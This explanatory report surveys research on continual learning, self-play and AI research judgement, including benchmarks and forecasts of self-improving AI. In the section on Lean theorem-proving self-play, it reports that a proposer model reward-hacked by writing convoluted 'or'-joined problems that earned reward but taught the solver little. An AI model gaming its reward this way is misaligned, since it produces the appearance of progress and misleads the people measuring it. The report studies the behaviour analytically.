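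Robert and Qader count more than 200 papers on self-distillation by August 2026 and regard this narrowing of a model's reasoning as the field's main problem. They also note that a self-distillation training step takes about twice as much compute as a GRPO step with the same budget, so the gain comes from needing fewer steps.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) instead trains a second network to read a document and produce a small set of LoRA weights that let the main model answer questions without the document. Developers do the slow training of the second network once, and each new document then takes a single pass. The main model's original weights never change, so removing the LoRA weights undoes any damage. But the second network can only produce the kinds of update it learned to produce, and storing the contents of a document is a much smaller task than building up a skill over months.

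### Products that learn from their users

At least one widely used product already updates a model's weights based on how people use it. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. According to Patel's June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from all of them to predict which edits people will accept. Javed says in the Training Data interview that Cursor pools data from many users and then makes one update. He believes Cursor does the same for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks.

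Pooling users' feedback works because everyone is teaching the model the same thing. Whether a user accepts or ignores a suggestion provides at most one bit of information, so a day's requests supply up to 400 million bits. One programmer who sees 1,000 suggestions a day would need about 1,100 years to supply as much. Pooling also protects the model's old abilities, because the examples in a varied batch push the weights in many different directions, and combining them leaves only the change they have in common.

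Updates to shared weights average away what a single user teaches. Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it should learn. In June, Patel knew of no product that updated its weights differently for different users. The obstacle is that one person's working week gives a human assistant plenty to learn from but provides too little data for current training methods. Storage is not an obstacle, since the smallest LoRA set in the Thinking Machines Lab experiments would take up about 6 megabytes per user.

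Patel imagines a way round this by the end of 2027. A model would work beside someone for a week, then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If it got a thumbs up, the base model would absorb what the session had taught it, by self-distillation or some other method, and the next version would start from there. The model would improve first at tasks close to its training, then at tasks close to those. But a single verdict on the week still wouldn't separate good decisions from bad ones. A good week may include several bad decisions, and if the teacher model didn't identify them as mistakes, it would pass them on to the next version.

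### Learning over a sequence of tasks

Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a system learns on the job, because each question is independent of the others. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) has six series of related problems, each with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

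A strong model may score well without learning anything, so the researchers also run each system with its memory wiped before every problem. The measure of learning is the gain

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with memory}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible. A system that averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

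In the June 2026 results, no system did much better than those that kept the whole history in context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% this way, and GPT-5.4 gained 20.1%. Most systems designed to manage memory did no better. Sonnet's gain fell to 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes, and the most expensive memory system gained only 8.6%. Agents often settled on a wrong idea early and kept it after feedback contradicted it. In the series on disease studies, none of them learned much.

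The results therefore support Patel's doubts about notes, but they don't show that updating the weights would work better, because Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that does this. The models they tested also predate the large gains of autumn 2026 on unfamiliar games, and each series has at most 90 problems, far fewer than months of work would involve.

Newer tests cover more kinds of work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a test by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and others that arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks in controlled sequences to see whether agents remember and combine what they learned. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series of five assignments from 89 professional roles. The assignments in a series differ, but knowledge from earlier ones helps with later ones.

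### The case for a new learning algorithm

Sutton and Javed think that these methods patch a learning algorithm that was never suited to the job. Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. No amount of training before release can supply it, so the agent has to keep learning wherever it is.

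Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In the interview for Training Data, he proposes giving every weight its own step size and having the network learn these sizes as well. Most would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that ought to change. He combines this with continual backpropagation, which steadily adds new random units, and describes the process as generating candidates and testing them. The combination is meant to let a model learn from one stream of experience, without large batches from thousands of users.

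Developers couldn't add this method to an existing model. According to Javed, the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge, so developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch. He adds that researchers explored learned learning rules between 2016 and 2018, but only for fixed families of problems. Oak Lab hopes to make the method work generally within a couple of years. Until it works at the scale of a language model, no one can tell whether forgetting is as curable as Sutton believes. CPO and replay have already reduced forgetting without requiring a new foundation model.

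Javed and Sutton also object less to pretraining than their reputation suggests. Javed accepts any amount of it, as long as the model keeps learning after release. Sutton expects that people will eventually copy an experienced agent and let the copy keep learning, which would make repeated training from scratch unnecessary.

### Rehearsing in simulations

Patel's most speculative proposal is that models make up for scarce experience by "dreaming". After a session with a user, the model would write practice environments that imitate what it had seen, attempt tasks in them thousands of times, and update its weights by reinforcement learning. EfficientZero did something similar when it searched ahead in its own predictions of Atari games. In the June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines a command that uses a huge amount of computing power for this practice, whereas the command in today's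 coding tools only writes a summary.

If dreaming worked, it would remove much of the difficulty with tasks that nobody can repeat. A model can't hold the same sales meeting a thousand times, but it could simulate it a thousand times. The benefit would depend on how closely the simulation resembled the real meeting, and Patel concedes that the world is much harder to simulate than a board game.

Sutton has little faith in simulations that people build, because any such program is tiny compared with the world it represents. For example, he says synthetic data can't supply other people's thoughts, which matter a great deal to anyone raising money from investors. But he and Javed do want agents to plan with world models that the agents have learned themselves. Javed argues that an agent can correct its own model whenever its predictions turn out wrong, while an engineer's simulator stays wrong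 until the engineer notices the error.

Dreaming falls between the two, because the model writes the simulator and could revise it after each day's work. Language models can already write programs that accurately simulate games that are new to them. A company's accounting software is a larger program of the same general kind, and a model could probably practice on a copy of it quite soon, but the user's most difficult customer would be much harder to simulate.

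## Whether a model can direct its own learning

A model that rehearses a user's work between sessions still depends on the user to decide what it learns. People can choose for themselves what to practise, and much of research consists of such choices. If a model could choose well, developers would not have to build an environment for every skill, and the model could keep learning after they ran out of things to teach it.

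### What counts as open-ended

The most widely applicable definition comes from Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider what a system produces over time, which could be inventions, proofs or successive versions of a program. An observer watches these products appear and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if there is always a product further ahead that is harder to predict:

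$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is some". The system is learnable if seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall\, t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable to that observer. Static on a television soon stops being novel, because once the observer knows it is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the pictures stay novel but are not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

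AdA, DeepMind's game-playing agent, met both conditions for a while. Its products were the successive versions of the agent during training, and the observer was a person trying to predict which tasks the next version could do. New abilities kept appearing, and they built on earlier ones in an order a person could follow. But after about a month of training, the novelty began to level off. AdA had 25 billion possible tasks, but they all took place in the same simple world, and its network was limited in size. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended with a time horizon of about one month.

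Hughes and colleagues argue that language models are not open-ended for an observer who has learned everything in the training data, because a fixed body of text eventually stops being surprising. No human has learned nearly that much, and in 2026 models proved things that experts who knew the literature had failed to prove. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model could keep recombining ideas in its context window if something outside the model tested the results.

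### Models that set their own problems

In self-play for language models, one copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, tries to solve them. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. As the solver improves, the old problems become too easy, so the proposer has to write harder ones to keep getting rewarded.

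Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a system around short Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one hidden. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the proposer's programs to find the right outputs, so nobody has to supply answers. The system started from a single example, a program that returns its input.

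If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem scores 0.5 if the solver gets it right in four of eight attempts, and 0.875 if the solver succeeds only once. The formula therefore gives the highest score to the hardest problems that the solver occasionally solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

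The main model was a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, specialised in code. Self-play raised its average coding score from 56.6 to 61.6 and its average mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1, although it set itself no mathematics problems. Its overall average was 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more. The gain was 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

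Much of this improvement probably came from abilities the model already had, as in the experiments on transfer between subjects. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general 7-billion-weight model scored 37.0 in mathematics, not far below the score after self-play. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points from self-play. The "zero" in the title excludes pretraining, during which the model had learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics.

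*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the Python checker as well. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is $1-2|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. This reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. However, the solver's most common answer may be wrong, and training then reinforces the mistake. The formula increases this risk by favouring questions on which the solver's answers are divided.

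Games avoid the problem because the rules determine who wins. In *SPIRAL*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a Qwen3 base model played noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. This raised its average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, while training the same base model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. But the self-playing model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps unless the researchers kept a separate average reward for each player's role.

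### How long the gains last

Most systems that pair a proposer with a solver stop improving early, although nothing in principle limits how long the two can improve each other. Huang and colleagues reported gains after three rounds of R-Zero. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that in a longer run, the 4-billion-weight model's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A modified version that kept the questions more varied improved through all five rounds and reached 52.6.

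In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) continued R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4, stayed roughly level for a few rounds and began to decline at round 9. To find an early warning, they trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. The difference had fallen to zero by round 3, so the system had stopped producing anything new before its accuracy peaked.

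As the television example shows, the measure would also rise if the questions turned into gibberish, because gibberish is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues use the measure to give more weight to unfamiliar material and to stop training when little new material appears. Stopping prevents the decline but doesn't give the model anything more to learn.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, recommend adding outside material and new sources of tasks, and enlarging the model as the tasks become richer. A July 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cites research in which self-play collapses unless the system both filters its training data and ties its rewards to reality.

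The best evidence of lasting gains comes from formal mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. For each problem the model had not yet solved, a second copy of it, the proposer, wrote a simpler, related one. A third copy, the guide, scored these new problems for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score much like the one in *Absolute Zero*.

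The system kept improving for 200 rounds. It solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. It also solved more problems in total than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family. That comparison favors the small model, which made about 1,600 attempts at each problem over the whole run, while the large one made four.

Bailey and colleagues also found why earlier systems stall. Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in several alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. These statements were difficult enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little, so the proposer was reward hacking. Under the DeepMind definition, an observer might find such problems novel for a long time, but few mathematicians would find them interesting.

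But the guide mattered less than this suggests. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-curve to each run to estimate the share of problems it would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When they also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit came from having a list of goals, which people had supplied. The researchers had also refined the guide's instructions by reading the problems from a long trial run and looking for flaws.

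In theory, a proposer could manage without such a list. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. If the network is well connected, a proposer can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially just by wandering from theorem to neighbouring theorem. But they note that real proposers tend to produce artificially complicated theorems of no fundamental interest, and they suggest rewarding variety to prevent this. The number of proved theorems could therefore grow without a similar growth in new ideas.

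### Whether a closed loop can produce new concepts

Byrnes believes that a closed system of language models cannot come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. This goes further than his argument about context windows, which concerned models with fixed weights. He accepts that self-distillation would count as real continual learning, because the weights change, but he doesn't expect an open-ended version of it to work. He has not argued for this belief at length.

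A critic pointed to a new theorem-proving system that seemed to advance much as human mathematics does. Byrnes replied that the system relied on a program, Lean, to check its proofs. People judged mathematical arguments for themselves long before such programs existed, and he thinks a closed system of language models would also have to judge them without such help.

The experiments so far fit his view. R-Zero, which has neither a checker nor a list of goals, soon gets worse, while the system that lasted 200 rounds had both. But these experiments used small models and rewarded them for solving problems rather than for forming concepts. In a narrow field, a checker alone can be enough for discovery. AlphaZero, judged only by the rules of the game, found strategies that changed how people play.

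It is also unclear how cut off from the outside world the models should be in a fair test. Human mathematics developed alongside trade, surveying and physics, which kept supplying problems and showed which ideas were useful. Even in Byrnes's thought experiment, the people sealed in a data centre for a century have a virtual world to explore, so the models should have one too.

One possible test would use a model trained only on texts from before 1820, which contain no group theory. Copies of the model would set each other problems, write up their findings and train on the results. If a later version used a concept like that of a group fluently and without notes, solved problems the original model could not, and then built further concepts on that one, the result would count heavily against Byrnes's view. It would still count against his view if the copies had used a proof checker, because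 a checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that a concept is worth having.

Patel has suggested a harder test of the same kind: how quickly could a model trained only on text up to 1700 work out general relativity? The model would have to recreate two centuries of mathematics and physics on the way, so failure would be weak evidence that it couldn't take the first few steps.

### Judging what to pursue

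In self-play, a model only has to choose its next exercise. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, then choose experiments without knowing how they will turn out. Models have become good at choosing experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent carried it out and reported back. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

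A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed, so a model that needed half as much scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has improved more steadily but more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123.

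All the tasks came with a clear goal and a quick, reliable score, which most research lacks. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models also did little to rule out chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the people in the strongest human runs first measured how much results varied between identical experiments and later ignored improvements smaller than that.

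The researchers had another model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature to judge their originality. Most of the successful ones combined known methods, and some altered one of the parts. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so a task that lasts 40 processor-hours and has a fixed goal may not require invention.

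*TasteVal* does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate study, comes closer. It asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Most models scored within the margin of error of chance, including Claude Opus 5, which came close to the human standard at choosing experiments.

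*TASTE* measures how well models match researchers' preferences, not how well they predict which proposals later succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also have scored badly. The researchers also often disagreed at first, and their agreement rose only after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the organisers dropped the less confident verdicts. Still, the two studies together suggest that models are much better at pursuing a goal than at choosing one.

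Mathematics shows a similar gap. Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that people have been automating the subject for more than a century, starting with calculation. Proof is higher-level work than calculation, and deciding which questions to ask and inventing new fields are higher still. Ord sees very little evidence that current systems can do this highest level of work. One reason may be that the value of a question, like that of Galois's idea, takes too long to become clear for models to practise on it.

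Patel accepts the point but argues that if AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound questions, much important work may not require that ability.

### The indirect route

In a November 2026 essay, Patel suggests that models could learn as people do even if reinforcement learning never teaches them to. Reinforcement learning would only have to make them good enough at AI research to find a method that does. This requires less than the laboratories' original bet, which was that enough practice would make such a breakthrough unnecessary.

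Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and working through a long list of conjectures only occasionally helps them do so. AI laboratories mainly want recipes that train models more efficiently or make them more capable, and they can measure both. They would gain a great deal from a system that tirelessly tried combinations of known ideas. Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because the main ideas were already available.

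In a follow-up discussion, Patel described a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. That work doesn't require expertise in any other field. But the study concerned progress in pretraining, so it doesn't show that the same kind of work would produce a new way of learning on the job.

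Laboratories already have ways to measure learning. Patel proposes timing how long a model takes to master a video game it has never seen. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that developers can make fast progress once such a measure exists, but the high-scoring models still can't learn a video editor's job. A better measure would have to cover months of varied work, so each result would take a long time. Some ideas would also be expensive to try. Sutton and Javed's method requires training a new foundation model from scratch, whereas a *TasteVal* experiment runs on one processor.

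The answer also depends on whether the missing method is a new combination of known parts. On-policy self-distillation is such a combination, and models that are good at running experiments might well improve it until it works reliably. Learning on the job might instead need an idea with no precedent in the literature, and *TasteVal* provides no evidence that models can come up with one.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. According to Patel, METR's evaluators spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought its use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic had reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February.

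Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

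Both findings could be true. The companies may use AI differently, and they measured different things. If progress depends mostly on computing power for experiments or on people's decisions about what to try, well-defined tasks can go twice as fast without the models improving any faster. In that case, Anthropic's gain is stronger evidence that AI speeds up work models already do well than that it speeds up the search for a new kind of learning.

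Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI improvement can sustain itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubted that better AI researchers could keep producing still better ones from a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosive improvement would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who put that chance above 50%, expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over AI research. Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord, like Erdil, thought a self-sustaining explosion unlikely, though Ord was interviewed in July, before most of the year's mathematical results.

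Jaffe and Sherburn showed how much such forecasts depend on research judgement. They put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group. The model's probability that improving judgement alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in large-scale research improves as fast as it did on their eight small tasks. The extrapolation also assumes that someone has already chosen the goal of the research.
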